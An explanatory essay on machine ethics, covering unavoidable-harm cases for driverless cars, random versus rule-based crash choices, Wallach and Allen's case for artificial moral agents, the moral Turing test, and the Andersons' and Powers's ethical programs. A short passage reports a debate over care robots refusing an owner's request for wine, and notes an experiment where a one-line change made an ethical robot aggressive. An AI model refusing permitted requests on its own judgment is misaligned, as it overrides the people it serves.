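# Can machines be given moral reasoning? Ethical algorithms, random choice and unavoidable harm

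## The question and the cases that raise it

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists began to treat it as a field in the 2000s, as software took over decisions that no person checked individually. Many of its examples involve driverless cars, because cars can kill and in some collisions every option harms someone. One proposal for such collisions is that engineers build a moral theory into the machine, or train it on moral examples, and let it work out what to do. A competing proposal is that the machine choose at random. Both raise the questions of whether the machine would act acceptably and whether it would be exercising moral judgment at all.

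Driverless cars are already on the road in large numbers. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reached 14 cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that they drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

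### Two cases

An unavoidable-harm case is one in which every available action harms or endangers someone. In the *two-against-one case*, the brakes of an empty driverless car fail as it approaches a crossing. The car can only stay on course and kill two pedestrians who are crossing, or swerve and kill another who is standing to the side. The *one-against-one case* is the same except that only one pedestrian is crossing.

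The details are chosen to exclude other problems. The car is empty, so there is no passenger's life to weigh. The case includes brake failure because a car with good brakes might face no dilemma. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that when people are already within braking distance, the safest course is always to brake hard without veering. All the pedestrians are equally blameless, since a person whose recklessness caused the danger might fairly bear more of it. The outcomes are also certain. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reviews the disputes behind each of these points.

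Certainty is the least realistic assumption. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids objected that engineers deal with risks of unknown size, and that philosophers' dilemmas leave out the questions of legal and moral responsibility that real crashes raise. According to Nyholm, Geoff Keeling replied that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and are useful for clarifying what we think matters. That seems right, within limits. Nobody can work out from the two-against-one case what a car should do on a wet road with a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. But a rule that handles probabilities still depends on some view about numbers of deaths, and the simple case makes that view explicit.

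Both cases descend from one that the British philosopher Philippa Foot invented in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot asked why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, yet are appalled at a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. In her answer, she distinguished negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver has a negative duty to all six men but cannot keep it towards all of them, so he should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help others, which is much harder to justify.

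Later philosophers moved the choice from the driver to a bystander at a switch, the most famous version of what they call the trolley problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, considered the same choice for a computer, with the driverless trains of airports and city metros in mind. A self-driving car resembles Foot's driver more than the bystander, because the car itself will kill someone whichever way it goes. Her reasoning implies that it should swerve in the two-against-one case, but gives no answer in the one-against-one case, where the injuries are equal.

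### A crash settled in advance

A human driver whose brakes fail has a second or two and mostly reacts. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a startled driver who swerves the wrong way, since there was no forethought or malice. The programmer works a year or more before the crash, without that time pressure. Lin suggests that a deliberate instruction that ends in someone's death could look like premeditated homicide, and an overlooked one like gross negligence. Handing control back to a human, if one is aboard, does not solve the problem either. Some simulator experiments that Lin cites suggest that a distracted driver needs up to 40 seconds to grasp what is going on.

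Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, likewise notes that the car reads its sensors in the moment, but programmers wrote the logic that turns the readings into a manoeuvre months or years earlier. Better engineering will not remove the problem, because even a car with perfect sensors can end up in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, where every possible path ends in a crash. Goodall's example is a car at a red light with traffic on all sides and a distracted truck driver coming up behind.

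A reflex also governs one car on one occasion, whereas software runs on a fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If those cars share a program, its response to the two-against-one case is in effect a policy that exists before the situation arises.

Outsiders can examine a car's crash policy in a way that they cannot examine a driver's reflex. An engineer or a court's expert can read the code, or run the same scenario through the software a thousand times and count the results. Reading the code is harder when nobody wrote an explicit crash rule. Yet as Hübner and White (2018) observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, a car will react somehow, whether its programmers provided for the accident explicitly or its general control setup happens to determine the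 response. The company's software therefore produces a response even if the company declines to consider the case.

### Three questions that come apart

Writers on driverless cars often treat three different questions as one. The first is whether the machine's behaviour is acceptable. The second is whether its way of deciding is justifiable, in the sense that someone could defend it to the people it affects. The third is whether the machine is exercising genuine moral judgment, which means reaching a moral verdict by grasping and responding to the reasons for it, rather than producing the same output some other way.

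Suppose a manufacturer programs its empty cars to hit whatever weighs least, to save on repairs. (Lin notes that a car that put its occupants first would have a similar reason to hit the lightest object, even if that object were a child.) In the two-against-one case, with three adults of ordinary build, this car swerves and kills one person instead of two. Many people would accept that behaviour, but no one would call the procedure behind it moral judgment. Hardly anyone would even accept the procedure, because it would send the car straight on into two small children if the adult at the side were heavy enough.

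If a long public inquiry favours steering towards the smaller number of people, and the manufacturer replaces the program with one that counts people and follows that rule, the car in this case moves exactly as it did before. Its procedure now has a defence, but the inquiry has not settled whether comparing the numbers two and one is a moral judgment.

Many people who work on machine ethics set the last question aside. Allen and colleagues want to defer it and ask how to make machines act as if they were moral agents, an idea Wallach and Allen later developed as functional morality. Their reason is practical. A machine that harms someone in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that doesn't protect the people near it. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, adds that even if machines can never be true moral decision-makers, engineers will still have to build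 some moral decision-making into them to prevent harm. Both points are sound, but neither settles the question for anyone who thinks a decision about who dies should be made by something that understands it.

### Algorithms and chance

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a computer can follow mechanically to get from an input to an output. A choice is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. For example, a car that counts the people in each path and steers towards the smaller group will do the same thing every time it meets the two-against-one case. In a random choice, the input fixes only the probability of each option. Randomness in this strict sense has to come from outside the program, for instance from electronic noise or radioactive decay.

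Computers often use pseudo-random choice instead of true randomness. Arithmetic produces a sequence of numbers that looks patternless but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. A toy version multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16, or xₙ₊₁ = (5xₙ + 3) mod 16. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, and it passes through every number from 0 to 15 once before it repeats. If the car stays on course for 0 to 7 and swerves for 8 to 15, each option comes up in exactly half of the cycle. Real generators use far larger numbers, so their output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the seed, but an investigator who has the seed can repeat the calculation and reproduce every result.

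A program that draws lots is still an algorithm, so algorithms and chance are not opposites. The two proposals differ in what decides where the car goes. The first uses a feature of the situation that is supposed to matter morally, such as the number of people in each path, while the second uses a random number. An engineer can also combine them by having the car compare the number of people in each path first and draw lots only when the numbers are equal.

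The people who install a lottery may have excellent moral reasons for it, above all fairness, but those reasons do not determine who is hit. This bothers Lin, who gives the example of a car that must strike either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. Favouring either because of her age looks like the discrimination that engineers' professional codes forbid. But choosing arbitrarily means choosing between lives without deliberation, when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to favour one of them.

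### Which moral reasons?

Engineers who want moral reasons to settle the outcome have to say which reasons count, and moral philosophers disagree about this. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one that has the best results. On this view, if each death is equally bad, the car should swerve in the two-against-one case, and both courses are equally good in the one-against-one case.

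In Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it. An agent must be able to will that everyone act on that principle, and must never treat a person merely as a means. The swerve does not use the single pedestrian as a means, because it would save the other two just as well if the side of the road were empty. Kantians still disagree about whether anyone may kill one person to spare two.

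In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross set out a theory that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, helping people and not injuring them. A weightier duty can override any of these in a particular case. Ross offered no formula for weighing them, so someone has to judge each case.

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and starts from character. It holds that the right act is what a just and sensible person would do in the circumstances. Much depends on how that person sees the circumstances, which makes the theory hard for a programmer to turn into a rule.

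Particularism is even more awkward. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, denies that morality rests on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one setting may count against it in another. If Dancy is right, no rule about numbers of pedestrians will hold in every case.

### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

Another question is how much of the ethics has to be inside the machine. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor uses the term "ethical impact agent" for anything whose actions do good or harm, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His three stronger kinds of ethical robot matter more here.

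- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, usually as safety features. Moor's examples include cockpit alarms that warn of nearby ground and cash machines that check the balance before they pay out.
- An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
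- A *full ethical agent* does this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

A car that always brakes and holds its lane would be an implicit agent, while one that weighed the harm to each pedestrian against other moral considerations, across many sorts of emergency, would be explicit. The lottery car looks implicit because its designers built their concern for fairness into the mechanism, and the car processes no ethical information during the crash. A car that only counts the people at risk falls somewhere between. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) concedes that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree.

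Moor recommends that research aim for explicit agents, which act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Moor thinks they don't need consciousness to do this, just as a chess program needs none to play well. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, disagrees fundamentally, arguing that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. The chess comparison also has a weakness. In a remark reproduced by Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, Lin says that in chess "we know what winning looks like", whereas in ethics the goal itself is in dispute. Moor's proposed test for a robot's competence partly answers this objection, since it depends less on whether the robot agrees with human verdicts than on whether it can justify its decisions persuasively. A sceptic could still say that a machine can produce a persuasive justification without understanding it.

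## Wallach and Allen's case for machine morality

The best-known argument for giving machines some moral reasoning comes from Wendell Wallach, a bioethics scholar at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen. They set it out in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), written with the consultant Iva Smit, and at length in their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). They want engineers to build artificial moral agents, machines that choose their actions partly by judging whether those actions are morally acceptable.

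### The argument step by step

The first premise is that machines will act with less and less human supervision. In 2006 Allen and colleagues cited driverless metro trains and robot couriers that were already working in hospitals. A credit card company's computer had also blocked Allen's card because a drive from Texas to California had left no trail of purchases. An employee removed the block over the phone. But Allen and colleagues ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

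The second premise is that designers cannot foresee everything such a machine will do. Hundreds of engineers in different companies build the parts of a complex system, and perhaps nobody understands how the whole system will respond to new inputs.

The third premise is that ordinary product safety is then not enough. Safety features deal with hazards that somebody has identified. To avoid harm in a situation nobody anticipated, a machine has to detect for itself that someone could get hurt, and choose accordingly. Wallach and Allen conclude that machines will need "ethical subroutines", parts of the program that assess the options morally.

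Allen (2010) argues in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that moral disagreement is less of an obstacle to machine morality than it seems. Philosophers concentrate on hard cases, but utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. Most machines that make harmful decisions cannot take even uncontroversial harms into account.

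The conclusion depends on what society chooses to build. Wallach allows that society could instead stop giving autonomous machines an ever wider range of tasks, and the 2006 article recommends more human intervention if moral agents turn out to have clear limits. But the authors also see a commercial incentive to build moral machines, since companies could use them in settings that would otherwise be too risky.

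The argument still has a gap. An ethical subroutine is also software, and its designers cannot foresee all of its responses either. It helps only if a machine can recognise, in situations that nobody listed, that someone could be hurt. That is plausible for running people over, but much less so for humiliating them or betraying a confidence.

### Two scales and three stages

Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales. The first is autonomy, or how much a machine can do without direct human oversight. The second is sensitivity to values, or how far it can detect morally relevant facts and use them. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article written with Wallach's help, starts with a hammer, which has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy, because it can turn on a furnace, but it is sensitive only to temperature.

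As machines move up these scales they pass through three stages:

- *Operational morality.* The designers decide in advance what the machine should do. They can anticipate, for instance, that an elderly patient will sometimes refuse medication, and program a care robot's response. This works in fairly closed settings where the machine has few options.
- *Functional morality.* The machine itself detects the morally relevant features of a situation and selects among its options in response. Suppose the patient refuses the pills because they would make her too drowsy for her daughter's visit, and no designer thought of that. A functionally moral robot would have to weigh her health against her wishes and her right to decide.
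- *Full moral agency.* This is the standing of a normal adult human. Wallach and Allen treat it as a distant possibility for machines.

A machine can approach functional morality along either scale. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy but responds to very few values. Software that advises clinicians on informed consent handles ethical considerations but has little autonomy, since it only gives advice. Allen says the stages are not meant to have sharp boundaries. They also do not match Moor's categories exactly, because Moor would still class an autopilot with some functional morality as an implicit ethical agent.

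The car in the two-against-one case ranks surprisingly low on this ladder. Its designers can foresee that brakes will sometimes fail near a crossing and can decide in advance what the car should do. If its sensors can count pedestrians, operational morality is enough. The argument from unforeseen situations is therefore stronger for the many unusual events of ordinary driving than for this well-known dilemma.

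### Acting as if

Besides the practical urgency, Allen and colleagues had another reason to settle for machines that act as if they were moral agents. The three authors disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they agreed that engineers could work on acceptable behaviour either way. Allen gives the example of armed forces, which were already paying for research on whether autonomous robots could follow the Geneva conventions. That question is pressing whether or not the robots are conscious.

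This is a legitimate division of labour, because a pedestrian's survival depends on where the car goes, whatever its inner life. But it assumes that a machine can behave well without real understanding. If people cope with new moral situations because they grasp the reasons involved, a machine without that grasp will fail in the unforeseen situations that functional morality is meant to handle. Allen and colleagues leave this question open, and think that only trying to build such agents will show how closely a machine can approximate ethical behaviour without emotions or consciousness.

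Another worry is that the word "moral" could lose some of its meaning when applied to machines. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* observes that we now call phones and cars smart without meaning that they are thoughtful or wise, so "thinking" has drifted away from insight. Allen replies that the word "artificial" guards against this, as it does in "artificial sweetener", and that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" may even make users wary of overestimating the machine. This is less reassuring because the title of his book with Wallach, *Moral Machines*, omits the word "artificial".

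### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In a top-down approach, programmers write a program that applies a stated ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments. Anyone can see which principles the machine follows, and it can explain its decision by citing the rule it applied.

Wallach and Allen doubt that a top-down approach can work alone. Their stock example is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require robots to protect humans from harm, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order. Even with this ranking, the laws don't settle what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders. A single principle such as utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules but requires too much calculation. The machine would need extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology. It would also need a point at which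 to stop tracing an action's consequences, which could otherwise go on indefinitely. Wallach and Allen conclude, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions".

The reviewer thinks this is giving up too early. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already programmed a narrower principle, the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm done as a side effect differently from harm used as a means. They aimed to reproduce the verdicts on trolley cases that people from very different backgrounds share, and their program produces reasons that humans can follow. This is a fair reply, because a rule for one type of decision can be easy to compute even if a complete moral theory is not.

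A bottom-up approach lets the machine learn its moral responses from examples, feedback or simulated evolution, much as children learn right from wrong before they can state any principle. Such systems are good at combining many kinds of input. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* adds that engineers could give one machine a moral education and then copy its software to the rest. This would save a lot of training for a fleet of cars, though every car would inherit the same mistakes.

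This approach also has serious faults. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* says that learning and evolution are very slow even on fast computers, and that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to reward, which raises the same moral questions that a top-down designer has to answer at the start. In one early trial, Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a simple neural network to judge short descriptions, such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved", as acceptable or unacceptable. The mixed results suggested that the network would need stated principles to become accurate or to offer any explanation. Allen and colleagues add that moral education is unreliable even with children.

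Wallach and Allen therefore favour a hybrid approach that combines stated principles with learned responses. Allen models it on human beings. We rarely have time to work out the consequences of an act, so we depend on trained dispositions to react acceptably. Afterwards we review what we did and adjust those dispositions out of regret, pride or a reasoned decision to live up to a principle. A car built this way might have a learned controller that brakes and steers within a fraction of a second, and a slower process that compares past manoeuvres with stated principles and retrains the controller.

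*Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of the book, treats virtues as a hybrid, since we can describe a virtue such as honesty explicitly but people acquire it through practice. Joining the two parts is difficult because something has to decide between a principle and a trained response when they conflict. Allen holds that duties, consequences and dispositions all matter and that none is paramount. This is a credible description of moral life, but it gives an engineer very little to program.

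### Emotions and social skills

Wallach and Allen think that reasoning may be insufficient even in a hybrid system. They call the other capacities people bring to moral decisions "supra-rational faculties", including emotions, social skills, consciousness and having a body among other bodies. For example, a person who notices that a joke has hurt someone does not usually infer it from a rule.

How much of this a machine needs depends on its job. A financial system could calculate net welfare with no emotional intelligence, but a robot in a patient's home has to read the patient's mood. Allen argues that a robot should reconsider an action that makes someone angry or sad, although it should not simply do whatever pleases people. A driverless car needs a modest version of these skills, for example to judge whether someone at the kerb means to step out.

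The case for giving machines emotions is weaker than the case for having them detect emotions. Wallach notes that robots without human desires, prejudices or fears might behave better than people do. Machines that display emotions may also deceive people. Allen's example is Kismet, a robot head built at MIT that could respond to a sad face by looking sad. People who see this may think the machine has more empathy than it does, which is dangerous if it cannot help with the cause of the sadness.

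### The moral Turing test

People disagree about what is moral, so it is hard to judge whether an artificial moral agent works. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing addressed a similar problem about intelligence by proposing a conversation test, which a machine passes if a questioner, communicating only in writing, cannot tell it from a human. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this test to morality in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000).

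The obvious adaptation is to restrict the conversation to moral questions, but this would favour machines that talk well. The authors therefore also considered a test based on actions, which runs as follows:

1. The testers collect descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine have actually done.
2. They delete every detail that would reveal which agent was which.
3. They show a judge the descriptions in pairs, one human and one machine, and ask which is the machine.
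4. If the judge identifies the machine more often than chance would predict, the machine fails.

A judge who guesses on 100 pairs will be right about 50 times. The judge would get 59 or more right by guessing less than one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical convention a score of 59 would count against the machine.

One defect is that a machine could fail by behaving too well. Startled drivers react in different ways, so a judge might identify the car because it always steers towards fewer people. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a comparative version in which judges say which of the two agents acted less morally, and the machine fails only if they choose it more often than the human. This removes the penalty for good behaviour, but a machine that occasionally does something appalling could still pass if it behaves well the rest of the time.

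The authors also objected that matching humans may be too low a standard. People lie, panic and favour their friends, and a machine that is indistinguishable from them may do the same. This objection is especially strong for cars, because a manufacturer, unlike a startled driver, cannot use lack of time as an excuse. But *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* notes that moral perfection may be beyond what any computer can calculate. The right standard presumably lies between the two, and the test does not help us find it.

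A judge also couldn't distinguish a car that hits the lightest object from one that counts people if both made the same manoeuvre. The moral Turing test therefore measures acceptable behaviour at best. Philosophers still debate it. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply to criticism in 2025.

### Objections and replies

In *Moral Machines?*, a critical essay on the book, Pritchard (2012) asks whether we could give an account of machines' moral education comparable to the one we give for children. We take great care over how children become moral agents because we will later entrust them with responsibilities. Wallach and Allen expect machines to advance by increments, so there will be a long period of partly formed agents.

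Wallach and Allen suggest borrowing from psychologists' theories of how children develop, but those theories describe how a learner improves, not what to entrust to one that may never finish developing. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* critic offers a better model in dogs, which can follow some rules under some temptations while their owners remain responsible for them. Partly moral machines could have a similar status, without being expected to mature.

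van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, go further. They reject each of the usual reasons for building such machines and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically. Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied in a joint paper, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They answered individually and often disagreed with one another.

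**Inevitability.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, yet nobody expects it to reason ethically. Their technical example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. Machines can evidently be useful in matters of life and death without making moral decisions.

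Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, replies that Corti only supports a person who is still doing the job. Fossa argues that if a machine takes over an entire task that requires moral agency when people do it, such as driving, it also takes over the moral part of the task. Society can forbid driverless cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them with some, and Fossa prefers the last. But the roboticist Alan Winfield sides with the critics. In 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, and Winfield did not consider them inevitable.

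Fossa is right that automating driving means automating its moral side, but the car need not do the moral reasoning, because its designers may do it beforehand. Another of the eight, Alejandro Rosas, expects highly capable machines to need moral reasoning one day, but thinks that in a crash that poses a trolley-type dilemma, the law should determine what the car does and the car should reason only about the facts.

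**Preventing harm.** Guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors prevent harm without making the machines moral. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that if harm is the concern, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a machine "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

Fossa answers with the example of a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her in a way that is physically safe. Many people would think that the robot wrongs her, so an action can be safe and still be immoral. The example is convincing on that point, but designers who had thought of such a patient could program the robot to stop, so it would need moral reasoning of its own only if they had not foreseen the case.

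**Unpredictability and trust.** The critics propose confining unpredictable machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, makes moves its designers cannot predict, but this harms no one because it only plays Go. The critics also find it inconsistent to describe machines as too complex to predict and then ask the public to trust them.

The philosopher Erica Neely replies that machines built for many purposes will not stay in narrow settings, and that we trust people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. The first point is decisive for driverless cars. Lifts face no trolley problems because the shaft keeps everyone out of the way, but a car that could travel only where nobody walks would be of little use in a city. The critics have a stronger case on trust. Winfield shares their doubts because nobody has run field trials to see whether people trust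 moral machines more. Winfield puts more weight on robots that can explain themselves, so that an elderly person can ask a care robot why it just did something and get a plain answer.

Some machine ethicists hope that a moral robot would refuse improper orders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and doubt that anyone can say in general whether it should obey. Neely agrees that preventing misuse is a poor reason for building moral agents, and argues that whether the robot should obey depends on its purpose. A robot meant to protect its owner's health should probably refuse, while one meant to help with physical tasks should fetch the wine. Winfield adds that moral robots create a danger themselves. In an experiment by Winfield and a colleague, changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive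 one.

One argument for machine morality is that machines could be better moral reasoners than we are, since they can be tireless and consistent and have no relatives to favour. But calling them better requires a standard of moral truth, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that we have one. They also fear that people will lose the skill of making moral decisions if they hand them over to machines.

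Rosas thinks this scepticism would also make human rights a fiction, which few of its proponents would accept. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who build ethical robots for elder care, are more cautious in the joint reply. They derive a machine's principles from cases on which ethicists agree, and hold that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on right conduct. Applied strictly to driving, this restriction would keep driverless cars off the road until people agreed about unavoidable-harm cases. The Andersons' approach therefore suits a robot that reminds people to take their pills much better than it suits the car in the two-against-one case.

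**Understanding ourselves.** The last reason is that trying to build moral machines will teach us about human morality. The critics object that people do not reason by ethical theory, since emotion, circumstance and evolution all shape their judgments. Winfield replies that even very simple computational models provide insights that are hard to get from human subjects. This may well be true, but it supports laboratory research, which a moratorium on sales would not affect.

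### How Wallach and Allen judged progress

Neither author expected quick results. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, was sceptical of predictions that machine intelligence would suddenly surpass ours, and thought friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress. In a later lecture, Wallach summed up progress on artificial moral agents since the book as "not very much". Philosophers had mapped the problem and a few computer scientists had started projects, most with little funding.

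By then AI researchers had begun similar work under the name "value alignment". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was promoting the idea, and in its first version machines would learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach told Russell that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality. Russell, by Wallach's account, had no idea what that meant. The two later organised workshops together.

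Wallach and Allen looked back on the book in a conversation published by the Carnegie Council, apparently in 2022. Allen still held that neither approach works alone, and blamed the failings of Delphi, a program trained to give moral verdicts, on its designers' reliance on bottom-up learning. Both had also taken seriously a criticism from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who asked why they concentrated on autonomy at all, since people and machines work together and people usually set the machine's role. She wanted more attention paid to arranging that cooperation well.

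Allen added that people do nearly all the adapting, as when they change how they speak so that a voice assistant will understand them. Wallach warned that the usual remedy for brittle machines, giving them more autonomy, makes them harder for people to predict. Some of the conversation is dated, because Allen was judging language models such as GPT-3, whose text lost coherence, and current models are far more capable. Wallach's point still applies to very capable machines, which can be just as hard for people to predict.

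They also admitted that the book had concealed a disagreement. Allen believes that machines could in principle be full moral agents, while Wallach doubts that engineers can reproduce some of the higher capacities involved in refined moral decisions. Wallach has also campaigned against weapons that select and kill people without human control. He argues that machines lack the discrimination and empathy needed to weigh civilian deaths, and that humans must stay responsible for the decision to kill.

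## Ethical theories turned into decision procedures

Wallach and Allen doubted that stated principles alone could guide a machine. Other researchers have tried to guide machines this way, and their work shows what an engineer has to put in, what the computer works out and what a car would do as a result. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) require an ethical theory for machines to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical to apply and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

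### A utilitarian calculator

The three researchers began with the theory that looks easiest to compute. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, held that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. Their program, Jeremy, asks the user to enter each possible action and each person it affects. For each person the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which the program scores from 2 down to −2, and one of three likelihoods, which it scores as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program then multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

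score of an action = Σ (pleasure × likelihood), summed over everyone affected

In the two-against-one case, suppose the user rates death as very displeasurable (−2) and very likely (0.8), and enters zero for anyone who survives. Staying on course scores 2 × (−2 × 0.8) = −3.2 and swerving scores −1.6, so Jeremy recommends swerving. In the one-against-one case, both actions score −1.6. The program displays both because they are equally right under the theory, and the car would need another way to choose.

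The coarse scales cause other errors. A badly broken leg would surely also rate as very displeasurable, the same as a death, so two broken legs would count for more than one death. The lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death scores −0.4, and five people at that tiny risk outweigh one person who is almost certain to die. Finer numbers, like those in the risk formulas that engineers propose for cars, would remove these errors. Choosing the number for a death is harder. If only pleasure matters, a quick death is bad mainly because of the pleasure it prevents. The program would then have to predict how long and how happily each pedestrian would have lived, and the car would tend to steer towards the old and the ill.

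Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, say this early work showed that a program can compute the right action according to a well-known theory. An ideal version might even apply the theory better than people do, since it would do the arithmetic exactly, favour nobody and consider every available action. But the team rejected the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which conflicts with the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save several.

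That intuition is strong in Foot's case of the judge who has an innocent man executed, but much weaker in her case of the tram driver, who is in the same position as the car. Jeremy's answer is therefore defensible here, although the same arithmetic would favour executing the innocent man.

### A Kantian consistency test

Kant called the principle behind an act its maxim, which states what the agent does, in what circumstances and for what purpose. His best-known test of a maxim is whether the agent could will that everyone act on it. Kant's standard example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could borrow money this way.

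Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, argues that rule-based theories suit machines because computers can handle rules efficiently, and that Kant's test offers a procedure that programmers could formalise. In its simplest form, a program would work roughly like this:

1. The programmer supplies a maxim, such as "When my brakes fail, I steer towards the smaller group in order to limit deaths."
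2. The program replaces "I" with "everyone".
3. It adds the result to a store of facts about the world.
4. It searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, it classes the act as forbidden, and otherwise as permissible.

Powers considers this plain deduction from facts as well as two more flexible versions. One uses a logic of common sense, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a promise normally creates trust, but not if an actor makes it on stage. The other resembles the way people revise their beliefs, and a new maxim has to fit with what the machine already accepts.

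The test gives the car no instruction in the two-against-one case, because the maxims of steering away and of holding course both pass. Every car with failed brakes could steer towards the smaller group without making the policy unworkable, and every such car could also hold its course so as not to turn the danger on anyone new. Powers allows in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a consistency test may be vacuous because it forbids only obviously contradictory maxims.

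The result also depends on how the programmer describes the act. The swerve falls under the maxim "I kill a harmless person whenever it serves my purposes", which would probably fail, since anyone who willed it for everyone would be putting their own life and purposes at risk. It also falls under "When a grey car's brakes fail at 4.12 p.m. outside this bakery, I swerve", which passes trivially because hardly any car will meet the condition. We can at least ask which maxim a person acted on, but a car has only the description its programmers gave it, so they make most of the moral judgements before the test begins.

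*AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program machines with a version of Kantian ethics expressed in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A more expressive logic can be used to test more complicated maxims, but someone still has to decide which features of the situation a maxim should include.

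### Duties that can be outweighed

Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm and improve oneself. Anderson and colleagues think his theory captures the complexity of moral decisions better than Bentham's or Kant's. But they object that Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which allows people to rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

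Their program W.D., named after Ross's initials, gave each duty a numerical weight and compared the weighted totals. The team came to think that fixed weights cannot express how duties relate to one another. Its next program, MedEthEx, advises on a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets separate scores from −2 to 2 for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program learns from cases on which ethicists agree, subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's in each case.

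| What the patient refuses | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
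| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

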